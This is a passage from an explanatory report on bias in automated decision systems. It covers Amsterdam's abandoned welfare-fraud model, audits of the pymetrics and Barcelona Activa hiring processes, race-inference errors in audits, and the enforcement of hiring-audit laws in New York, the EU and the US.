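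The elected city council had little more influence than the Participation Council. City councillors learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the live trial, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

### The first bias test

Before testing the model for bias, the city had to decide what a fair result would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much this choice matters.

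| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure was more about the model's efficiency than its effect on vulnerable groups.

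Equal results for both groups on the city's measure would still have left a gap between people with sound applications. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch people with sound applications (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26% of the Dutch. The city's staff also decided which applications were sound, so if they judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the measured gaps were wrong.

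To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality or gender, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

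The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Overall, Lighthouse Reports judged the original model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

The team then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the opposite for the other applications. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. The model still wrongly flagged men more often, since the team had corrected only for nationality. It also treated full-time parents worse relative to other applicants than it had before, but the city had not checked for this.

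De Zwart had also warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a whole, it might treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A disaggregated evaluation would find such a gap only if someone thought to examine that group.

### The live pilot

By spring 2023, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. In its public entry, the city said that the model was better at choosing applications and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then tried it for about three months on nearly 1,600 real applications, where a flag could lead to an investigation.

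The pilot failed on both of its main criteria. The city wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that needed attention. It was also biased again, in the opposite direction.

| | Wrongly flagged more often: by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often: by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
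| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The makeup of the training data probably explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, because they came from people whom caseworkers already suspected. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applications needed investigation. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means the odds that a case needs investigation are 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. Among real applications, the odds would be 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. A threshold that seemed to pick out probable problems would send many sound applications to investigators.

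Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, and pointed out that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer needless investigations, but the change in bias is harder to explain. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were at greater risk too.

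With so few applications, chance could account for some of this. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men, or 15%. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged 146 of them. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 12. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the city could not vouch for the model than of how biased the model was. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

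The team wanted about one more year to improve Smart Check. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What people concluded from the trial

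The officials who ran the trial considered it a reasonable experiment. De Koning said they had wanted to see whether the model worked, not to continue regardless of the result. The strongest evidence for this view is that the city looked for bias, found it and stopped before the model could affect many more people. The city also gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data it could not legally share.

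The testing was less reassuring than this suggests, because the reweighted model had passed the bias test on nationality before the pilot. If the city had treated that result as final, as organisations that audit a system only once might, it would have introduced a model that did not work as promised. The city discovered this only through the live trial, which exposed real applicants to the model's mistakes. The project team also wanted to continue, so the decision to stop depended on an official who would have had to defend the model in public.

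De Zwart drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the city had taken something that was "fundamentally a bad idea" and applied every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result, since the council had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate. Amnesty presents the case as the failure of an "ethical" algorithm and as evidence that technical repairs do not work.

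Some of the findings support the critics. The labels depended on staff judgement, the reweighting did not produce equal treatment in practice, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city had no benefit to weigh against the harm. But a threshold that was too low does not show that the purpose was wrong. The pilot also fits badly with Amnesty's claim that such systems inevitably target marginalised people. It wrongly flagged more women and parents, but its mistakes also fell more on Dutch applicants than on those of other nationalities. The objection to the system's purpose does not depend on these results, because a successful pilot would not have answered it.

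Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation that works with government bodies, takes a position between these two. It would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, without protected characteristics such as gender. It also wants authorities to test whether good evidence supports each criterion in a profile. It tested three criteria in a profile that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had used to find misuse of a grant for students living away from home. It found no statistical support for age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home helped to predict misuse, but was so closely linked to migration background that Algorithm Audit considered it inappropriate too.

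Amnesty thinks DUO's failure to document why it chose the three criteria should have been enough to reject them. Instead, the audit looked for a statistical justification afterwards. Amnesty also criticises using random samples to establish how common misuse is. Such samples still reflect inequalities in society, and a correlation does not explain why one group breaks a rule more often.

Algorithm Audit and Amnesty both rejected DUO's profile, so the case does not show which approach is better. They would disagree about a criterion that predicted misuse and had no strong link to a protected group. Smart Check shows that leaving out protected characteristics is not enough, as Algorithm Audit's own work on distance also suggests. But the pilot did not test the rest of Algorithm Audit's approach. The 3,400 training cases were not a random sample, and a model trained on randomly chosen applications,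 with clearer labels and a higher threshold, might have done better.

One city's pilot is not enough to establish whether such a model would be fair or useful. It covered one model for a few months, and accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications separately. If they did not, the city had no direct comparison between the model and its caseworkers. When the city later repeated some of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its original figures, though the results were broadly the same. The pilot is good evidence that careful preparation does not guarantee a fair system, but it does not show that every such system will fail.

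### What refusal leaves in place

After Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, caseworkers again chose which applications to investigate, although the city's own test had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

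This is a strong objection to stopping at refusal, but it is weaker against people who also want to change the existing process. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always considered that process discriminatory. Amnesty says the same human rights problems arise when officials profile people without a computer. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harms. The alternatives they suggest include clear categories that people can debate in public, reforms that make the resource less scarce, and partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

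For welfare checks, a city could investigate any application with a factual discrepancy and choose others at random. Random selection would not single out any group, but it would find far fewer problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applications contain a serious problem and the city has time for 70 investigations. Random selection would find three or four. Caseworkers, whose investigations find something slightly less than half the time, might find about 30. Random selection would also still harm some claimants, because some undiscovered mistakes would later become debts for the people who made them. How much a city should give up to avoid profiling is a political question that it could not settle with the pilot's data.

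The city could also have kept its caseworkers and tried to correct their bias, using what it had learned while building the model. The test had already shown which groups the caseworkers wrongly flagged more often, and clearer instructions or a second opinion might have helped.

### Finding people who are owed money

De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In 2019, Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, had similarly called on states to look for technology that improves welfare instead of detecting fraud. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and the city's distrust of claimants. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the money might have paid for more staff to contact people in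 person.

The city could not have used Smart Check's training data to find people who had never applied for welfare, because the data came from investigations of people already in the welfare system. It would have needed records of people outside that system. For example, it could have compared the population register with income data and written to everyone who seemed to qualify but received nothing. This might not require prediction, since the welfare rules already state who qualifies. However, combining those records would raise some of the same privacy concerns as SyRI, so the city would need a clear legal basis and limits on using the records for anything else.

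The existing data could have helped people who did apply. When an application had a missing document or an inconsistent figure, someone could have called to help the applicant correct it instead of opening an investigation. The model might still have flagged the wrong people, but they would usually have lost only a few minutes on the telephone. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme likewise uses its predictions to offer help that families can refuse.

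Offering applicants help is safer only if it isn't also used to investigate them. If staff passed what they learned on these calls to investigators, applicants would have good reason not to answer. A search for unclaimed benefits could also miss people who don't appear in the records. Someone with no registered address might qualify for welfare but never receive the letter.

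## Whether audits and laws catch the harm

Someone turned down by a model cannot tell from one refusal how it treats everyone else. In Amsterdam, the city and a group of journalists tested the welfare model on claimants' behalf, but few organisations give outsiders so much access. Most people depend on someone else to measure the right thing, and on a law or public outcry to make the organisation act on the result.

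### Who does the checking

In an internal audit, an organisation checks a system it makes or uses. Its staff can examine the data and ask colleagues why they made each choice, but they have an interest in a good result and may not have to publish a bad one. In a commissioned audit, the organisation pays an outside auditor, who gets some of this access but usually works on questions agreed with the client. In an independent audit, outsiders decide what to examine and can publish their findings without permission.

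Independent auditors often have the least access to evidence. *Gender Shades* could test face-analysis products by sending them photographs, but the records of whom a hiring tool has rejected belong to the company that sells it and the employers that use it.

Laws do not always use "independent" in this sense. New York City requires an independent auditor to check certain hiring tools every year, but the employer hires that auditor, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This makes it a commissioned audit under the definitions above.

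### The four-fifths rule

Hiring audits in the United States usually look for adverse impact, using a test that federal agencies set out in 1978. A selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to put down to chance. The first condition gives the four-fifths rule its name. To check the second, an auditor calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

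where s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If two groups really had the same chance of selection, a gap that large would appear only about one time in 20.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses the example of a warehouse job and a finance job to explain how an average can hide discrimination.

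| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the less-selected group | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 (white) | 1.4 | Pass |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (Black) | 2.8 | Fail |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 (Black) | 1.0 | Pass |

For the finance job, z = (0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.8, so the gap is statistically significant as well as large. Pooling the jobs hides this gap because more Black applicants than white ones are recommended for the warehouse job, which doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

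The significance test protects employers from accusations based on a handful of cases, but it also makes harm to small groups hard to prove. If the finance job had only 20 applicants from each group and the tool recommended 12 white and 8 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would fall to 1.3 and the job would pass.

### Three audits of pymetrics

The assessment company pymetrics sold employers a screening tool based on online games, and researchers have audited it in all three ways. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, speed of thought and trust. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in pymetrics' own database. The model recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. Each position drew about 2,400 applications on average, so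 an employer was unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

Pymetrics' choice of target for its models was data-first, because an employer can easily supply its current staff as examples. To stop the models from reproducing the make-up of that workforce, pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each one before using it.

Researchers at pymetrics published selection rates for many groups and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. In a study that the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

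Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) then carried out an independent audit, reported in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

The researchers' pooled figures matched the company's. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, and every impact ratio was above 0.8. But US guidelines on discrimination apply to each job separately, and when they tested the positions one at a time, many failed.

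| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

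Black applicants sent 39,986 of their applications (25.87%) to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. (The paper gives this percentage as a share of applications, though Stanford HAI's summary calls it a share of applicants.) Pooling positions by type of occupation also hid nearly all of this adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering.

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Bommasani and colleagues applied a stricter standard to account for this, which reduced the share of positions found to have adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not. They expect the true number of affected applications to be higher. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those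 who do not.

The study does not establish why the company's adjustments failed to prevent this. One possible reason is that later applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics balanced a model, so the model behaved differently on them, as Amsterdam's reweighted model did on new applications.

Adverse impact can also start an investigation, but it is not illegal in itself, and an employer may be able to defend its method by showing that it serves a business need. The researchers could not test that defence because they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. They also studied only one company that uses games, and a tool that screens résumés might give different results.

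### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Pymetrics counted the results of a job applicant's games towards every application they made through it for the next 330 days. Companies sometimes shared a model, in which case rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other. A disability that affects how someone plays the games could therefore count against them at many employers for nearly a year.

Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of people, the overall average, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten (0.418^10). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful calculation using each position's actual rejection rate and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

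A good test would also produce some repeated rejections, since a weak candidate may be unsuitable for all ten jobs. To show that shared software made a difference, the researchers looked at an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict. But the economists had tried to make the applications equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age, so the companies had less reason to agree about them than about real applicants.

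A simulation gives better evidence that the repeated rejections did not reflect a general lack of ability. The researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers simulated a more realistic range of applications, people needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

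Discrimination law may offer these people little protection. It covers groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and age, and people who play the games in an unusual way may not belong to a protected group. An audit of a single employer would also miss the problem, because it would record only one of each person's rejections.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

The pymetrics study covers one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines most of a hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst chooses search terms, looks for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then makes the final choice. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

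Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists for different kinds of job were less equal.

| Jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
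| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women were less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time and better-paid work, and the gap was especially wide for women aged 46 to 55. Candidates from outside Spain were also shortlisted much less often than Spanish ones, though the records covered few people from outside the EU and did not include candidates' language skills.

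Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts match people to vacancies. This claim is a little too strong, because analysts may respond to what people write in their profiles, and the data did not include qualifications or work experience. The audit gives good evidence of unequal outcomes but cannot separate the effects of the software, the analysts and the candidates' backgrounds.

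Better records might have made that possible. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or which keywords they used. The vendor did not show the auditor or Barcelona Activa, the agency responsible for the process, how its software matched and ranked people.

The audit also found a possible case of exclusion that an impact ratio could not reveal. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the data. The agency may have failed to register them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the dataset.

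An audit's result can also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio would have risen from roughly 0.69, a fail, to 0.87, a pass. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. That seems sensible, although Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems.

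### When nobody has recorded race

Auditors often have no record of people's race, so some infer it. A common US method combines surnames with addresses. With only two groups, the calculation is

P(Black | surname, area) = P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) / [P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) + P(white | surname) × P(area | white)].

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If someone with that name lives in an area with 0.3% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents, the probability that the person is Black is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0006) = 67%. In an area where those two shares are reversed, it is 18%. The method would probably label the same person Black in the first area and white in the second.

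In the earlier clinic example, wrong labels made a gap look smaller because the labelling errors were unrelated to the model's errors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that wrong labels can also make a gap look larger. They used records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postal area, then calculated the gaps between racial groups twice, first with stated race and then with inferred race. The method for inferring race also used first names.

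| Extra monthly premium compared with white people | Using stated race | If wrong labels only mixed the groups | Using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Asian people | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Hispanic people | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

The method labelled about 32% of Black voters as white. Mixing the groups this way should have shrunk the gap for Black people, but the measured gap grew by about 29%. Both the mistakes and the premiums depended on where people lived. Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions still left the measured gap about 31% too high.

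Location has an unusually strong effect on premiums in these data, because all drivers of the same age group and sex in an area have the same premium. The errors could be smaller in an audit of hiring. But an auditor who knows only the inferred labels cannot tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the one measured, so the finding is a serious warning for regulators that allow this method. Colorado's draft rules on testing insurers and New York's guidance for insurers both anticipate the use of inferred race.

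In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried to do without individual labels when auditing the profile that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had used to look for misuse of grants. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to find groups that a system treats differently, then checks the differences on data it has not used before. The cluster most often marked as high-risk contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. Group statistics from the national statistics office showed that this fitted the known disadvantage to students with a non-European migration background.

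This was an easy test of the method, because the profile itself used type of education, distance from the parents' home and age. The software's results partly repeated those rules, and the researchers still needed official statistics to show which ethnic groups the rules affected. Such statistics may be more useful than the software, since an auditor can obtain them without recording any individual's ethnicity. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for the discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation, but by then DUO had used the profile for more than ten years.

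### Whether companies respond to a bad result

A 2019 re-test of face-analysis software is the best-known sign that an audit can change a product. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen at all three companies named in *Gender Shades*. The re-test also covered two companies that the first study had not tested, and one of them, Amazon, did worse than all three. This suggests that publicity, and not just general technical progress, helped reduce the errors, though two companies are a small comparison group.

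The companies named in the first study also had strong reasons to respond, because anyone could repeat the test and customers could buy a rival product. But a job applicant does not buy the hiring tool and may never learn which company made it, so legislators have tried to make audits compulsory.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) has applied to employers since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. Employers that use these tools must obtain a yearly audit, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use them. The fine for a violation can reach $1,500 a day.

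The law requires employers to publish an impact ratio but not to stop using a tool with a low one. The audits cover race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability. They may also repeat the mistake that hid the problem at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and that its worked example seems to merge all positions.

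Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that an employer can properly say it is not covered if human managers play the main part in the decision. A recruiter might count as playing the main part even if they look first at the highest-scoring applicants and never reach the rest.

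As a result, outsiders can rarely tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. For the research in *Null Compliance*, students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website. They found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among 267 employers with open jobs in the city, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Most of the published audits showed ratios above four-fifths, but they are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law does not cover it.

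New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and the New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's public telephone line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditors' independence and the data they used.

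All 32 of those companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not show how many others should have published one. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a complaints system that loses most complaints would produce little evidence either way. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

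Enforcement may now become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. It is not yet clear whether these changes will lead the department to find discrimination. Even without much enforcement, the law has led some employers to stop using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on how those employers chose people afterwards.

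### The law in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure, which could expose a weak proxy before anyone builds a model on it. Holstege and colleagues note that the Act lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. How this fits with EU privacy law is still uncertain.

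Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so it leaves out many private employers. The assessment must identify the groups affected, the risks to them and the ways they can seek redress.

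The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but according to Galdón-Clavell, an agreement in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, people in the EU must rely on older laws, such as those on equal treatment, which prohibit indirect discrimination but set no numerical threshold like four-fifths.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination, including disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without enough justification, even if nobody intended it. Most harms from poor data or proxies would count as disparate impact. In 2025, President Trump told federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing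 that enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine contradicts Title VII.

An executive order cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so applicants can still bring their own cases. But they have to find the evidence themselves, and a federal agency is less likely to help them.

Some states have passed their own laws. In 2024, Colorado adopted an act requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but in 2025 it postponed the act's start. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

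### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in the US in 2023, claiming that its hiring algorithm had discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, could decide whether applicants can hold the company that sells a hiring tool responsible, as well as the employer that uses it.

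In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim about age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law continue because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The applicants now want to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

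Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two replies Workday filed on 10 November 2026, in which it opposed the class actions and asked the court to break up the age claim. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

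The pymetrics findings could help either side in a dispute like this. They suggest that a vendor's good average results across jobs should not protect it from claims about particular jobs. But if the harm varies from job to job, a vendor can argue that applicants did not all face the same practice and should sue separately, which few people could afford to do over one rejected application.

The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and a hearing on the age claim is due on 9 March 2027. If the collective claim fails, applicants may try other legal routes. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, people are suing another hiring company under consumer-reporting law, arguing that an applicant's score is a report whose existence the company should have disclosed.

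### Asking who chose the objective

Even a strictly enforced audit can leave a system's aim unexamined. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, give the health-care algorithm that predicted cost as an example of a system that could pass such an audit. The risk, which they call "bias laundering", is that a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They do not accuse auditors of doing this on purpose.

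They want every audit of an important system to answer four questions:

- who defined the problem, which alternatives they considered and why they chose each proxy
- who controls the data, the model and the contract, and whether the organisation can stop using the system
- who benefits, and who bears the errors and the cost of correcting them
- who can challenge a decision and get it changed in time

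Ragnedda and Ruiu's proposal would not need a new regulator, because governments could add its questions to existing assessments. The voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US measurement laboratory, already includes deciding whether an AI system is appropriate at all. The EU assessment encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu want to make participation compulsory for important public uses, and want communities to influence a system's objectives before deployment.

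The main objection is that courts and companies need tests with clear answers. A judge can check whether an impact ratio is 0.67, but reasonable people may disagree about whether an employer had a legitimate aim. Business groups raise a similar concern about AI laws more generally. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, given as evidence to New York's city council, Tomkowitz (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need clear, objective and public standards before enforcement begins. Without them, a company could pay for an assessment and still not know whether it had complied. Organisations could also treat an assessment with no definite standard as a form to fill in with reassuring phrases.

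The objection is a good reason to keep numerical tests, but they are less objective than it suggests. The same pymetrics data passed when researchers pooled the positions and failed when they separated them, so somebody had to decide which comparison was right. A regulator could settle that by requiring results for each position.

Parts of the four questions can also become definite requirements. An auditor can check whether an organisation wrote down its reasons for choosing a target, whether it tried any others, and how those would have changed who was selected. For a pymetrics model, that could mean comparing a target based on resemblance to current staff with one based on how well new recruits later did the job. The comparison would show applicants and courts how the choice of target had affected each group, though it would not settle which target was legitimate.

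Under US law, people who challenge a hiring method can already argue that a less discriminatory one would have met the same business need. To make that argument, they need to know what else the developer could have built. Bommasani and colleagues had records of millions of pymetrics's decisions but could not see how the company had developed its models, so they could not tell whether a fairer model had been available.

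## Whether automated systems treat minorities worse than the people they replace

Even if pymetrics could have built a fairer model, an employer might reply that the one it bought was still fairer than its own recruiters. Defenders of data-first products often make this comparison. Recruiters have prejudices too, so even a biased model can reduce discrimination if it is less biased than they are. Critics instead compare the product with one built around what people need, or with having no product at all.

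A product's defenders and critics can both be right. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 40% of a minority's qualified applicants, a model rejects 30%, and a short work trial would reject 15%. The model is better than the recruiters, but an employer that chooses it still makes twice as many of these mistakes as it would with the trial. The defenders' case depends on how badly people decide, which researchers have measured in some detail.

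### How large employers treat identical applications

Bommasani and colleagues compared pymetrics's records with about 83,000 invented applications from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), the largest US experiment on hiring discrimination. Kline and colleagues chose up to 125 entry-level jobs in different counties at each of 108 large companies, and sent four pairs of applications for each job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They assigned the names at random, so any consistent difference in the response had to come from the names.

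Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, or roughly 23% compared with 25% for those with white names. The impact ratio is about 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The experiment was large and the applications were otherwise alike, so it could detect a much smaller gap than the one needed to fail the rule.

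The gap varied a great deal between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no clear average gap between men and women because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A model with a small bias could therefore reduce discrimination at one company and introduce it at another.

Screening software may have influenced some of these decisions, because the applications went through online portals that could have included it. Kline and colleagues found that the gap varied little between the outside firms that ran these portals, so the software is unlikely to explain the differences between companies. It could still have contributed to the average gap if all the portals had a similar bias.

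Companies that called applicants from the same few telephone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment, had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an employer may be able to treat applicants more equally by reorganising its recruitment, whether or not it uses a model.

### Fines at a Dutch benefits agency

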